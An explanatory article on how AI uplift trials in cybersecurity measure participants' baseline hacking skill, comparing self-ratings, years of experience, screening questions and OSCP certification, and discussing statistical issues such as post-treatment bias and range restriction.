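# Measuring baseline hacking skill in trials of AI assistance

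## What an AI uplift trial measures and why starting skill matters

An AI uplift trial measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what people can do. In a cybersecurity trial, participants are randomly assigned to an AI arm, which may use the system, or a control arm, which may not, and both arms attempt the same hacking tasks. The uplift is the difference between the two arms' results. Governments and AI developers use such trials to judge whether a model would help an attacker break into computer systems, a question that tests of the model alone cannot settle.

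Each participant has two possible results, one with AI (Y₁) and one without (Y₀). That person's uplift is Y₁ − Y₀, but a researcher can observe only one of the two results. Trials therefore assign AI at random, which makes the two arms similar on average in talent, motivation and everything else. The control arm's mean result is then a fair estimate of how the AI arm would have done without AI, so the estimated uplift is the AI arm's mean result minus the control arm's. If participants chose for themselves, the most able might be more likely to choose AI, and their advantage would inflate the estimated uplift.

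*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), an early study at Meta, tested the company's Llama 3 405B model on 62 employees without random assignment. Each volunteer spent an hour on one challenge without the model, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with it. Any change in performance between the two hours could have come from the model, from techniques the volunteers had just learned, or from meetings that cut into the second hour.

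"Uplift" can be zero or negative, which makes the word slightly misleading. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) make this point in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about 16 studies in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. The studies had a median of 110 participants. The interviewees also stressed that uplift is always relative to what the control arm has, which is an ordinary search engine in some trials and a human expert or different software in others. The same model can therefore look very useful in one comparison and barely useful in another.

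### The tasks

Many trials use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are security puzzles in which the participant looks for a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. Finding the flag proves success, so no one has to judge the attempt.

An attack chain is the sequence of steps in one complete simulated attack, typically from surveying a network to gaining full control of a machine on it. Chains vary widely in length. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a 32-step chain through a corporate network and a seven-step chain against an industrial control system. Because a failure at one step usually blocks the next, modest differences in skill compound. Someone with an 80% chance of success at each of four independent steps finishes the chain 41% of the time, compared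 with 81% for someone with a 95% chance at each step.

Penetration testing, the professional work that these exercises imitate, is an authorized attack on a real organisation's systems to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Automation* that testers must choose what to attack, judge when the evidence supports a reportable finding, and stay within the systems they have permission to touch. These demands, and the lack of a flag to capture, make penetration testing harder to score. In their trial, 40 people spent eight hours testing identical copies of a simulated company network, and experts graded each finding from 1 point (information with no demonstrated impact) to 8 (complete control of a target). The AI arm averaged 65.95 points and the control arm 26.75, an uplift of about 39 points, but the highest individual score, 158, came from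 someone working without AI.

### Three uses of a skill measure

Participants in a trial vary widely in hacking ability. Baseline skill is a participant's hacking ability without AI, measured before random assignment to an arm. Researchers use this measure to decide who may enter, make the two arms comparable, and estimate uplift separately for novices and experts. Because these uses have different requirements, a measure that is good for one can be nearly useless for another.

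A skill measure used to decide who enters a trial only has to separate people above a minimum threshold reliably from those below it. People who cannot operate the basic tools may fail every task with or without AI, so a trial full of them would show no uplift even if the AI could help others. Screening can greatly reduce the pool. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) describes a project that screened 269 candidates for a two-day hacking experiment and ended with 61. A ten-question quiz on fundamentals might work well for screening even if every experienced person scores ten out of ten, because researchers don't need to rank people far above the threshold. The threshold also affects which attackers the results apply to. Real attackers do not volunteer for trials, so, as Paskov and colleagues note, researchers recruit students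 or professionals as proxies, and a badly placed threshold selects proxies for the wrong attackers.

To help make the arms of a trial comparable, a baseline skill measure must correlate with the outcome. Random assignment balances the arms on average, but any single assignment can leave them uneven. Suppose a trial randomly splits 40 participants, 20 of them experts, into two arms of 20. About one time in nine, one arm will get at least 13 of the experts. Researchers guard against this with stratified randomization, which assigns people at random within groups of similar skill, or they adjust for baseline skill when they analyse the results.

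Either remedy helps only to the extent that the measure predicts performance in the trial. If its correlation with the outcome is *r*, adjustment removes roughly a share *r*² of the random variation in the uplift estimate. The skills test in the screening project had a correlation of 0.344 with later hacking progress. Taken at face value, that would remove about 12% of the variation, which is useful but equivalent to recruiting only about 13% more people. A correlation of 0.7 would help about as much as nearly doubling the sample. The measure doesn't need to isolate hacking ability for this purpose, so even typing speed would work if it predicted the results.

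Estimating uplift separately for novices and experts is the most demanding use of a skill measure, because the measure must be accurate along the whole scale. A quiz that everyone experienced aces cannot separate competent practitioners from outstanding ones. Putting people in the wrong group also makes the difference between groups look smaller. Suppose AI raises novices' completion rate by 30 percentage points and experts' by nothing. If the groups are the same size and the measure puts a fifth of each in the other, the apparent uplifts become 24 and 6 points, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 18. Testing for a difference between groups also requires a larger sample, about four times that needed for the overall effect according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials.

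Skill at using AI also matters, alongside hacking ability. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift in people who had never used generative AI, because they would not know how to work with it. A novice hacker may be better at using AI than an expert hacker, so researchers who measure only hacking ability can mistake one skill for the other.

### What one average can hide

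An invented example shows why separate estimates are worth the effort. Two trials each have 100 people in the AI arm and 100 in the control arm, half of them novices and half experts. Each entry is the number of people who complete an attack chain.

| | Control arm | AI arm | Uplift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A, novices | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 30 |
| Trial A, experts | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0 |
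| **Trial A, everyone** | **30 of 100** | **45 of 100** | **15** |
| Trial B, novices | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0 |
| Trial B, experts | 25 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 30 |
| **Trial B, everyone** | **30 of 100** | **45 of 100** | **15** |

The rows for everyone look the same in both trials, but the AI affects novices and experts differently. In Trial A it brings novices most of the way to the experts' level, a pattern known as skill levelling. In Trial B it helps only the experts, which widens the gap. The average also depends on the mix of novices and experts who sign up. With 80 novices and 20 experts in each arm, the average uplift in Trial A would have been 24 points. With 20 novices and 80 experts, it would have been 6, even though the AI's effect on each group was the same.

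The two patterns pose different threats outside the trial. Wan and colleagues distinguish between AI that lets more people carry out attacks and AI that lets existing operators do more. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model the expected yearly damage from one type of attack, in its simplest form, as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Uplift for novices mostly adds attackers, while uplift for experts affects the other factors. An expert who works twice as fast can make twice as many attempts, and one who becomes more capable can attack better-defended and more valuable targets.

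Group size also matters. If 10,000 newcomers would attack given the ability, Trial A's figures imply that AI assistance raises the number who are capable from 1,000 to 4,000. For 100 experts, Trial B's figures imply a rise from 50 to 80. The 30 additional experts could still do more harm than the 3,000 additional newcomers, depending on what they attack. Defenders would prepare for newcomers by fixing well-known weaknesses everywhere, and for experts by guarding a few critical systems.

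Modelling has not settled whether AI helps low-level or high-level attackers more. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern across nine attack scenarios. They relied on judgements from nine human experts for one scenario and from language models acting as experts for the other eight, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Trials give more direct evidence when they report results by skill tier (a group of participants with similar baseline skill), as Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) do in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

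Skill may be ceasing to matter. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concluded from an analysis of their misuse that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from the earlier trial to AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions themselves. The agents, built on models publicly available in April 2026, solved every challenge in under an hour each, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge.

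If everyone with AI succeeds on tasks like these, a tier's uplift is 100% minus its unaided success rate, so novices must show the larger gain. This is a ceiling effect, because the tasks are too easy to separate people once they have AI. Skill may still matter on harder tasks. In the penetration-testing trial, Yu and colleagues also ran their AI agent alone. It scored 76 points, well above the control arm's average, but never gained a foothold on the internal network. Of the 20 people working with the same agent, 13 obtained findings there. People were still adding something, although the comparison does not show how much of it depended on their experience.

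### Why the measurement must come before assignment

A trial can sort people into skill tiers only by a measure that AI has had no chance to change. Suppose each arm contains 30 beginners, 30 intermediates and 40 experts, who complete the task 10%, 50% and 80% of the time. AI doesn't change these rates, so each arm has 50 completions. The researchers give a skills quiz after the task and count everyone who fails as a novice.

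In the control arm, the beginners and intermediates fail the quiz, so all 60 count as novices. Of these, 18 complete the task, or 30%. In the AI arm, the intermediates learn enough from the AI's explanations to pass the quiz. Only the 30 beginners now count as novices, and three of them complete the task, or 10%. The intermediates count as experts, which lowers that group's success rate from 80% to 67%. AI therefore appears to lower the success rate by 20 percentage points among novices and 13 among experts, although it changes nobody's result on the task.

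Statisticians call this post-treatment bias. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain it with a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. If the class works, the students who still show little interest in politics afterwards are the hardest to engage, and comparing them with uninterested students who never took it can make a useful class look harmful. The bias can run in either direction and be of any size, and a larger sample does not remove it. Montgomery and colleagues found some form of this mistake in 35 of 75 experiments published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. The bias also arises when researchers drop participants partway through for seeming unskilled, so entry checks belong before assignment too.

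Taking part in a trial can also change how participants rate their own skill. Someone who has just spent eight hours failing without AI may rate their ability lower than they would have that morning. A participant who has learned that they will get no AI may also not try as hard on a baseline test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends collecting baseline data before randomization or before participants learn their arm, and recording when the data were collected.

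Measuring skill first also has a drawback, because the measurement can change the participants. Blackwell and colleagues (2025) formally analyse this trade-off for experiments in which early questions prime participants to react differently later. In a hacking trial, practice or fatigue is the more likely problem. A hands-on pre-test, meaning a challenge given before randomization to measure baseline skill, may teach a novice something that AI would otherwise have supplied, which would shrink the measured uplift. The comparison between arms remains fair because both take the same pre-test, and the effect should stay small if the pre-test takes place some days before the trial and uses tasks unlike the real ones. These precautions cannot correct a skill score that AI has already altered in only one arm.

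## Self-ratings and years of experience

The quickest way to measure baseline skill is to ask participants about it, which takes minutes. Researchers can have them rate their own ability, check off the tools they have used, count their years in security work or send in a résumé. The answers reflect confidence, exposure to tools and employment history, but researchers need to measure how well participants can hack.

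### Rating one's own ability

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of novices using AI on CTF challenges, includes a simple self-rating question: "How would you rate your penetration testing and hacking skills?" Participants have to decide for themselves what the points on the scale mean. One person may think "intermediate" means having finished a course, and another that it takes five years of paid work. People also judge themselves against those around them. The best hacker in a university class may choose the top rating while a much more skilled professional with brilliant colleagues chooses the middle one.

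Self-ratings also tend to bunch together. In *SCORPION Cyber Range* (2024), an evaluation of a training platform at the University of Murcia, 31 computer science students and instructors rated their general computing skills from 1 to 5. Eighteen chose 4, ten chose 5 and three chose 3, so such a rating does little to distinguish them.

A list of tools is more concrete, since people either have or haven't used a given program. But someone who tried a tool once in a class ticks the same box as someone who uses it every week, and a strong hacker may prefer other tools.

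People also have a reason to exaggerate when a study pays them to take part. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (Alami, Zahedi and Ernst, 2024) describes recruiting through Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies and does not verify the skills they claim. In two of the surveys, 914 and 1,000 people answered the screening questions, and about 48% passed each time. Some of those who failed had the wrong kind of job, but others pasted the question back as their answer or admitted knowing nothing about the topic.

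The sample that reports the most experience may even be the least trustworthy. *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies* (Kaur, Amft and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 706 self-declared software developers from six sources. Those from Amazon's crowdwork site MTurk reported the most security experience overall, but Kaur and colleagues recommend a screening survey for MTurk participants because of fraudulent answers.

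Experienced people may also understate their skill to get into a trial that pays only novices. A quiz won't reveal this, because anyone can fail on purpose.

### A test against hacking scores

Švábenský and Vykopal (2018), in *Challenges Arising from Prerequisite Testing in Cybersecurity Games*, compared self-ratings with performance. Their 67 players included university students, finalists in a high-school cybersecurity competition, a Slovak incident response team and attendees at a network security conference. Each person played one of two hacking games in a two-hour session. Each game had levels worth 100 points in total, and players lost points for using hints.

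Before playing, everyone took a short multiple-choice quiz on knowledge relevant to the game and rated their certainty in each answer on a five-step scale. They also rated their experience with three tools, used for scanning networks, exploiting vulnerabilities and attacking passwords. The options were zero experience, beginner, intermediate and expert, and the median of the three ratings was the player's self-rating.

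Forty-seven people played the first game. The table gives R², the share of the variation in performance that each measure explained.

| Measure taken before the first game | Game score | Levels finished |
|---|---|---|
| Five-question quiz | 17% | 14% |
| The same quiz, with certainty ratings | 31% | 24% |
| Self-rating on three tools | under 7% | under 7% |

Both versions of the quiz were statistically significant predictors, and the self-rating was not. In a trial with similar participants and tasks, adjusting for the quiz would help about as much as recruiting 20% more people, or 45% more if the quiz includes certainty ratings. Adjusting for the self-rating would help no more than recruiting 8% more people.

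Certainty ratings are also a kind of self-rating, but they were quite useful. They showed that eight players had guessed at least one correct answer and that seven were confident in at least one wrong answer. People may therefore judge a specific answer better than they judge their general expertise.

The results did not hold in the second game, where neither the quiz nor the self-rating predicted how well the 20 players performed. Two of the four quiz questions were too easy, and a third was so unclear that Švábenský and Vykopal accepted answers they had originally considered wrong. As a result, 16 of the 20 got at least three questions right, a ceiling effect that left little variation in the scores.

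Both the self-rating and the quiz failed to predict how some players in the first game would score. Two people who rated themselves zero scored 79 and 72 points, against an average of about 50. Another answered every quiz question correctly but became frustrated in the second level and quit with 8 points. Švábenský and Vykopal suggest that most players knew the Linux command line well enough to work out unfamiliar tools as they went. A checklist of tools would not measure that ability, which may be what separates good hackers from poor ones.

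The experiment is weaker evidence against self-ratings than it first appears. The scale was coarse, with three questions and four levels, and no player's median reached "expert". The sample of 47 players was also small. An R² just under 7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.5. The quiz without certainty ratings had a correlation of about 0.41, well inside that range. Švábenský and Vykopal doubted that a larger sample would make the self-rating significant, but an R² of 6% would be significant with about 65 players.

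The weak result is unlikely to be due to players exaggerating to get in, because they received no reward for taking part. Švábenský and Vykopal also cite an earlier competition in which organisers used self-reported knowledge to balance the teams. The teams turned out unequal, and the organisers recommended a short quiz instead.

### Years of experience

A participant's years of experience depend on what the researchers count, though the number seems more objective than a rating. *Battle Ground* (2023), an experiment with ten members of a university CTF team, asked how many years had passed since each person started CTF activities. Someone who entered one competition four years ago would give the same answer as someone who has competed every weekend since.

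Years of employment can also misrepresent hacking skill. A person with ten years in security may have spent them writing policies or managing audits without ever attacking a system, while a gifted hobbyist may never have worked in the field. Asking about the type of experience as well catches some of these cases. The US intelligence research agency IARPA (2025) did this when screening people for its GAMBiT hacking experiments.

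Researchers also use years of experience to grade how difficult tasks are. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines apprentice-level cyber tasks as those that typically require less than one year of experience, and expert-level tasks as those that require ten or more. These labels are easy to understand, but they encourage readers to assume that anyone with ten years' experience could do the expert tasks.

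Research on hiring gives reason to doubt that experience predicts performance well. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, combined 81 samples of workers. Across the 44 samples with data on job performance, covering 11,785 people, the correlation between experience before hiring and performance afterwards was only 0.06. For experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations it was 0.07, which accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in performance. The correlation with performance in training was 0.11.

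On the LSE's business blog, the same researchers suggest two reasons. Most measures of experience ignore how well a person did the earlier job, and the same job title can mean different work in different organisations. Both problems apply to résumés, where "security engineer" may describe someone who breaks into networks or someone who renews certificates. A résumé still gives reviewers employers and projects to check, and they can use it to sort people into ordered categories such as R1 to R4.

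These correlations probably understate how useful years of experience would be in a hacking trial. Employers have usually turned away the weakest applicants, so the people in hiring studies are more alike than a mix of students and professionals. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found two exceptions, although both rest on few studies. Experience predicted job performance somewhat better when people had just started a job, and experience with specific tasks predicted performance in training. Participants in a hacking trial are also newcomers, since they work on an unfamiliar system for a few hours or days. Asking how often they have done the kind of task in the trial may therefore work better than asking how long they have been in the field.

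Programming offers a closer comparison. Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå (2014) had 65 professional developers from eight countries solve 19 Java tasks over two days. They built a skill scale from the results using the Rasch model, in which a person's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between their ability and the task's difficulty. *Do you really code?* (Danilova et al., 2021) cites Bergersen's finding that the link between experience and skill fades after about four years. If hacking is similar, years of experience can help separate beginners from people with some practice, but not competent professionals from outstanding ones. The measure would then be more useful for screening than for estimating uplift among experts.

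In at least one trial of an AI security tool, experience predicted little about performance. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an AI agent that helps administrators manage the rules for signing in to company systems. Self-reported experience was not perfectly balanced between the two arms, so the researchers included it in their analysis. Experience had a significant effect on accuracy in only one of the four tasks, and no significant effect on speed. However, most participants were highly experienced, so there were few beginners to compare them with.

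### Asking about specific tasks

Researchers can improve a self-rating by breaking it into concrete tasks. *Building and Validating a Scale for Secure Software Development Self-Efficacy* (Votipka, Abrokwa and Mazurek, 2020) does this for developers who write secure software. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do a particular task, and in other fields it correlates with actual skill.

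Votipka and colleagues drew up a list of tasks from published security frameworks, had 22 experts review it, and used it to write 58 statements beginning "I can". Developers rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. Over several rounds with 311 developers, the researchers dropped statements that were confusing or did not fit consistently with the rest. Nearly 40% of respondents did not understand a statement about non-repudiation, which means preventing people from later denying what they did. The final scale has 15 statements, nine about finding and dealing with vulnerabilities and six about communicating with others on security.

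The researchers also tried to prevent exaggeration by telling participants that the survey was about software development in general. They revealed its real purpose only at the end, when participants could withdraw their answers. A hacking trial can't easily hide its subject, but it can avoid telling applicants which answers will qualify them for the trial.

The scale's reliability was 0.92, meaning that about 92% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and not chance. Those differences could be in confidence rather than hacking skill. If a boastful person overrates their ability on all 15 tasks and a modest person underrates theirs, both will give consistent but inaccurate ratings.

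There is some evidence that the scores reflect more than confidence. They had no significant correlation with a general measure of belief in oneself, and developers who had never found a vulnerability scored about 18% lower on the first group of statements than those who had. Developers with more than 11 years of experience scored higher on communication, but years of experience did not help predict scores on finding and dealing with vulnerabilities. However, all of these comparisons are between self-reports, and Votipka and colleagues say further work is needed to establish whether the scale measures actual skill. The scale also covers defensive work, so researchers running a hacking trial would need to write statements about attacking systems and check the answers against performance.

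### Catching false claims

Screening questions test a claim of skill directly. Danilova and colleagues developed 16 for studies of programmers and tried them on programmers, on people who could not program, and on users of the crowdwork site Clickworker who said they could program. They also paid non-programmers to try to pass. The six questions they recommend, which include choosing the best description of a compiler and working out what a few lines of simplified code return, are easy for anyone who codes. Of the Clickworker users, 42% scored lower than every programmer whose skill the researchers had verified.

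False claims on that scale would badly distort a comparison of skill tiers. In the earlier example, where AI adds 30 percentage points for novices and nothing for experts, an expert tier that was really 42% novices would appear to gain about 13 points.

Chatbots have since made such questions much easier to cheat on. Alami and colleagues therefore switched to written tasks, such as coding a short function, and warned applicants that they would check the answers for AI use. Of the 200 completed entries, 197 passed, but 30% of applicants dropped out, probably because the warning scared off unqualified people. The warning may have screened out more of them than the check did, since the researchers checked answers with ChatGPT, which is unreliable at detecting AI-written text.

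Researchers still use the older questions. *What Motivates Whom?* (2026), a survey of open-source programmers, required applicants to answer four questions from Danilova and colleagues correctly. *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026) displayed the code as images to make it harder to paste into a chatbot, and about 30% of the ten people in a pilot passed. Current chatbots read such images easily, so this adds only a small inconvenience. Danilova and colleagues have also tested time limits, but a chatbot can answer in seconds.

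This kind of cheating harms an uplift trial more than ordinary noise does. A novice who is good with AI could pass as an expert and then perform like one in the AI arm, and the researchers would wrongly credit the result to hacking experience. Supervising the questions in person or over video is a better safeguard than making them harder, because harder questions also exclude genuine participants with less experience.

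### The case for asking anyway

One advantage of self-reports over tests is that they take little effort, and almost everyone will answer a few questions about their background. Švábenský and Vykopal designed their quiz and self-rating to take eight minutes at most, and some players still found them inconvenient. A longer test would probably drive away more people, and if busy professionals are the first to leave, the trial loses the experts it most needs.

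Self-report questions can also cover experience that a short test can't. A five-question quiz tests only five pieces of knowledge, so it could easily miss that someone has spent years attacking websites but never a corporate network. That history could explain why AI helped the person on one task and not on another. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* also asks participants whether they have used AI in penetration testing as a tool, a partner or an agent, which lets researchers separate experience with AI from experience with hacking.

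Researchers can make honest answers more likely by using a supervised test to decide whom to admit, then asking about experience after admission but before assigning anyone to a trial arm. Participants then have nothing to gain by exaggerating.

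## Certifications such as OSCP

Researchers may not need to run a supervised skills test if participants hold a professional certification, because another organisation has already tested them. Overstating one's skill, the main problem with self-ratings, doesn't help anyone pass an exam, but a holder can still hide a certificate to get into a trial for novices. How well the certificate measures baseline skill depends on what the exam required and what help candidates could use.

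### What the exam requires

The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) is a penetration-testing certification from the training company OffSec. According to OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020, last updated August 2026), candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six machines while a proctor supervises remotely. Three of the machines are stand-alone and are worth 20 points each, 10 for getting in and 10 for taking full control. The other three form a small corporate-style network worth 40 points. Candidates start there with a username and password, as if they had already stolen a login.

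The pass mark is 70 points out of 100. After the hacking part of the exam, candidates have another 24 hours to submit a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat each attack. They can lose all the points for a machine if they document it poorly, so a good hacker who forgets to take screenshots can fail.

A practical exam such as OSCP should predict performance in a hacking trial better than a multiple-choice exam, where the candidate only has to recognise the right answer. In both the practical exam and the trial, a hacker facing an unfamiliar machine has to work out what to look for, try things that may fail and decide when to give up.

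Some hacking studies have nevertheless screened people on knowledge alone. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) describes an online test on topics such as network scanning and types of attack, with ten questions drawn at random from a pool of 18. Applicants needed seven correct answers, and 71 of 95 passed. If each question had four options, someone who knew five answers and guessed the rest would have had a 37% chance of passing.

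Knowledge exams have the advantage of breadth. A hundred questions can cover a hundred topics, while the OSCP exam covers six machines in a day, so a candidate who has seen similar machines before has an easier exam than an equally skilled candidate who hasn't.

### Whether candidates could use AI

A certificate is a good measure of baseline skill only if candidates worked without AI. OffSec bans chatbots and large language models from all its exams except the OSEE, because it considers using them similar to getting help from another person. The ban also covers writing the exam report. OffSec does allow passive features such as the AI summaries in Google's search results, so the exams are not completely free of AI.

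Other companies have different rules. TCM Security, which also certifies penetration testers, lets candidates use AI if they disclose how, according to its *AI Tools and Certification Exams*. A certificate earned this way reflects both baseline skill and skill at using AI. That may suit employers, whose staff will use AI at work, but researchers running an uplift trial need to separate the two, so they need to know which rules applied when a participant took the exam.

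The OSCP exam also forbids mass vulnerability scanners and tools that exploit weaknesses automatically. If a trial lets its control arm use such tools, participants in that arm will work under easier conditions than in the exam. Someone who narrowly failed the OSCP might do well there.

### What a pass can hide

OffSec reports only a pass or a fail, and people can reach 70 points in very different ways. One candidate might take over the whole network and get into each stand-alone machine without gaining full control of any of them. Another might take full control of all three stand-alone machines but only the first machine on the network. Both earn the same certificate, although only the first has shown the ability to move through a network, which a long attack chain requires.

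Older certificates vary even more. Before November 2024, OffSec awarded the 40 network points only to candidates who took over the entire network, and gave up to 10 bonus points for practice exercises, so a candidate could pass with 60 points from the stand-alone machines, 10 bonus points and nothing from the network. OffSec has since dropped the bonus points and introduced partial credit for the network.

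The certificate also doesn't record how many attempts the holder needed. SpecterOps' *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025) is by a holder who passed on the third try. On the first, he or she did well on the stand-alone machines but struggled with the network. Repeated attempts give people time to learn, but also more chances to pass by luck. Someone with a 40% chance of passing each time, and no improvement between attempts, has a 78% chance of passing at least once in three.

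An OSCP also doesn't show how recently its holder passed the exam, because it never expires. Since November 2024, people who pass have also received a second certificate, the OSCP+, which lapses after three years. Holders can renew it by passing another exam or completing a continuing education programme, so a current OSCP+ doesn't prove that they passed an exam recently. The OSCP+ also requires an annual maintenance fee, so a holder's certificate may have lapsed because they didn't pay, not because they lost skill. Researchers can learn more by asking participants when they passed the exam than by asking whether their certificate is current.

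### A test against hacking performance

*Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies*, the screening study from the first section, provides rare direct evidence of how well the OSCP predicts hacking performance. Its data come from GAMBiT, a project on whether defenders can exploit attackers' cognitive biases, such as reluctance to abandon a plan that has already taken a lot of time. Like trials of AI assistance, GAMBiT needed participants who could cope with a demanding hacking task, although it did not compare people with and without AI.

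*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, in which participants spent two eight-hour days trying to break into a simulated company network of 38 virtual machines and steal valuable data. Only one complete route, through 13 of the machines, led to the deepest targets. The researchers ranked each person's progress along it from 1, the entry point, to 12. Some participants encountered decoys designed to trigger their biases, such as fake administrator accounts, while others attacked the same network without decoys.

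Candidates first filled in a screening questionnaire. Those who passed took a custom CTF test called Cedar Bunny, which determined whether they could enter and whether they joined the "open" or the "expert" division. The table combines Beltz and colleagues' figures for their two rounds of recruitment.

| Stage | People remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the questionnaire | 269 | |
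| Passed the questionnaire | 203 | 66 |
| Completed the skills test | 148 | 55 |
| Passed the skills test | 100 | 48 |
| Received a date for the exercise | 89 | 11 |
| Completed the exercise | 61 | 28 |

A strict test explains only part of the drop from 269 to 61, because 100 people qualified and 39 of them never completed the exercise. More candidates dropped out before finishing the skills test (55) than failed it. Some of those 55 may have started, found it too hard and given up. Others may not have had the time, a drawback of hands-on testing that relying on certificates avoids.

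OSCP holders scored higher on Cedar Bunny than non-holders (p < 0.001) and got further in the exercise (p = 0.002). If holders and non-holders were equally good, a gap in progress at least this large would arise by chance in only about one in 500 studies. The p-value alone does not measure the size of the gap, but if the test was two-sided and included all 61 participants, it corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.39 between holding the certificate and making progress.

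Cedar Bunny scores had a correlation of 0.344 with progress. On these figures, a yes-or-no question about a certificate predicted performance about as well as a test the researchers had to build and run. The sample is too small to say which predicted better. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are about 0.15 to 0.58 for the certificate and 0.10 to 0.55 for the test.

The researchers also predicted progress from OSCP status alone, then added the test scores, which explained a further 5.2% of the variation. The test explains about 12% by itself, so more than half of that seems to overlap with what OSCP status explains. The rest could come from differences in skill among people with the same status, such as a strong hacker and a weak one who both lack an OSCP.

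That extra 5.2% is fairly uncertain. With 61 participants, it would be statistically significant only if the certificate and the test together explained about a quarter of the variation, but the rough correlation of 0.39 implies that they explained about a fifth.

Both measures might have predicted performance better in a different exercise. Most participants did not get past the second of the 12 ranks, so many people of different ability got nearly the same result (a floor effect). The decoys also added variation unrelated to skill, since participants who faced them made less progress than those who didn't (p = 0.0495).

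Splitting participants into two divisions by test score gave weaker evidence of a link between scores and performance. Beltz and colleagues found that the expert division got further than the open division, but with a p-value of 0.0424. Weaker evidence would be expected, because a division treats someone just above the cut-off the same as the top scorer. IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR2* (2025) also reports that more skilled people made more progress, in a round with 20 participants and no decoys.

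None of these results shows how well an OSCP would predict performance in an AI arm. If AI does much of the hacking, holders and non-holders may perform similarly, and the certificate would then predict performance mainly in the control arm.

### Why the correlation is probably too low

People who failed Cedar Bunny never entered the exercise, so nobody knows how far they would have got. This causes range restriction, where a correlation is weaker because researchers observe only part of the range of scores. The entrants' scores were more alike than those of everyone who took the test, but luck, fatigue and the decoys still affected their progress just as much. Differences in skill therefore accounted for a smaller share of the variation in their progress than they would have if everyone had entered.

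A standard correction estimates the correlation in the full group:

r_full = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation among entrants, and *u* is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of everyone's scores divided by that of the entrants' scores. If the 148 scores followed a bell curve and the top 100 passed, *u* is about 1.45. The correction then raises the correlation from 0.344 to about 0.47, and the share of variation that the test explains from 12% to 22%.

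This calculation assumes that the 61 people who completed the exercise were typical of the 100 who passed, and that progress rises steadily with the test score. The second assumption is doubtful here. Most of the people who passed got stuck by the second rank, so those who failed might not have done much worse. In that case the correction is too large. But the calculation also ignores the 66 people who failed the questionnaire, and including them could widen the range of skill further.

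If researchers screen participants as strictly as GAMBiT did, 0.344 is the better guide to how much the test will help them compare the two arms. Researchers who admit everyone from beginners to professionals should expect a higher figure.

Range restriction also makes the comparison between the certificate and the test less fair. The researchers selected people on their Cedar Bunny scores, which narrowed the range of those scores most. This probably reduced the certificate's correlation less, since people without an OSCP could still enter by passing the test. The certificate may therefore look better relative to the test than it really is. But its value in a mixed pool is probably understated too, because the non-holders in the exercise had all passed a hacking test and were likely to be better than non-holders in general.

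### When almost nobody has the certificate

Asking whether participants hold a certificate doesn't distinguish between those who lack it. A first-year student and a veteran of hacking competitions may both answer "no", and in a trial for novices almost everyone will. When few participants hold the certificate, it also explains little of the variation in performance. If holders outperform non-holders by one within-group standard deviation, the certificate explains 20% of the variation when half of the participants hold it, but less than 5% when one in 20 does.

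The certificate can't rank elite professionals either if nearly all of them hold it. It is most useful when the pool has many people on both sides of the pass mark, so it suits screening professionals better than sorting a mixed group into several skill tiers.

### The cost of requiring one

Certification also depends on being able and willing to pay. When OffSec introduced the OSCP+ in November 2024, it charged $1,699 for the exam without a course, including two attempts, and $249 for a further retake. An employee whose company pays spends nothing, while an equally skilled student or self-taught hacker may have no reason to spend that much. The exam also takes a full day, plus time for the report, and many people would want weeks of preparation first.

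If researchers admit only certificate holders, they exclude skilled hackers who lack a certificate from the study and any payment it offers. This can also distort the results. People who learned through a professional course may use different methods from those who taught themselves, and AI may help the two groups by different amounts. Criminal hackers have little use for a credential that impresses employers, so a trial made up entirely of OSCP holders may not represent the attackers governments worry about very well.

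The GAMBiT screening study, *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies*, therefore proposes accepting either the certificate or a passed skills test, to balance efficient recruitment with a diverse sample. Certificate holders avoid hours of testing on skills they have already demonstrated, and skilled people without a certificate can still qualify. This approach might also have kept some of the candidates GAMBiT lost before they completed Cedar Bunny, if any of them held an OSCP.

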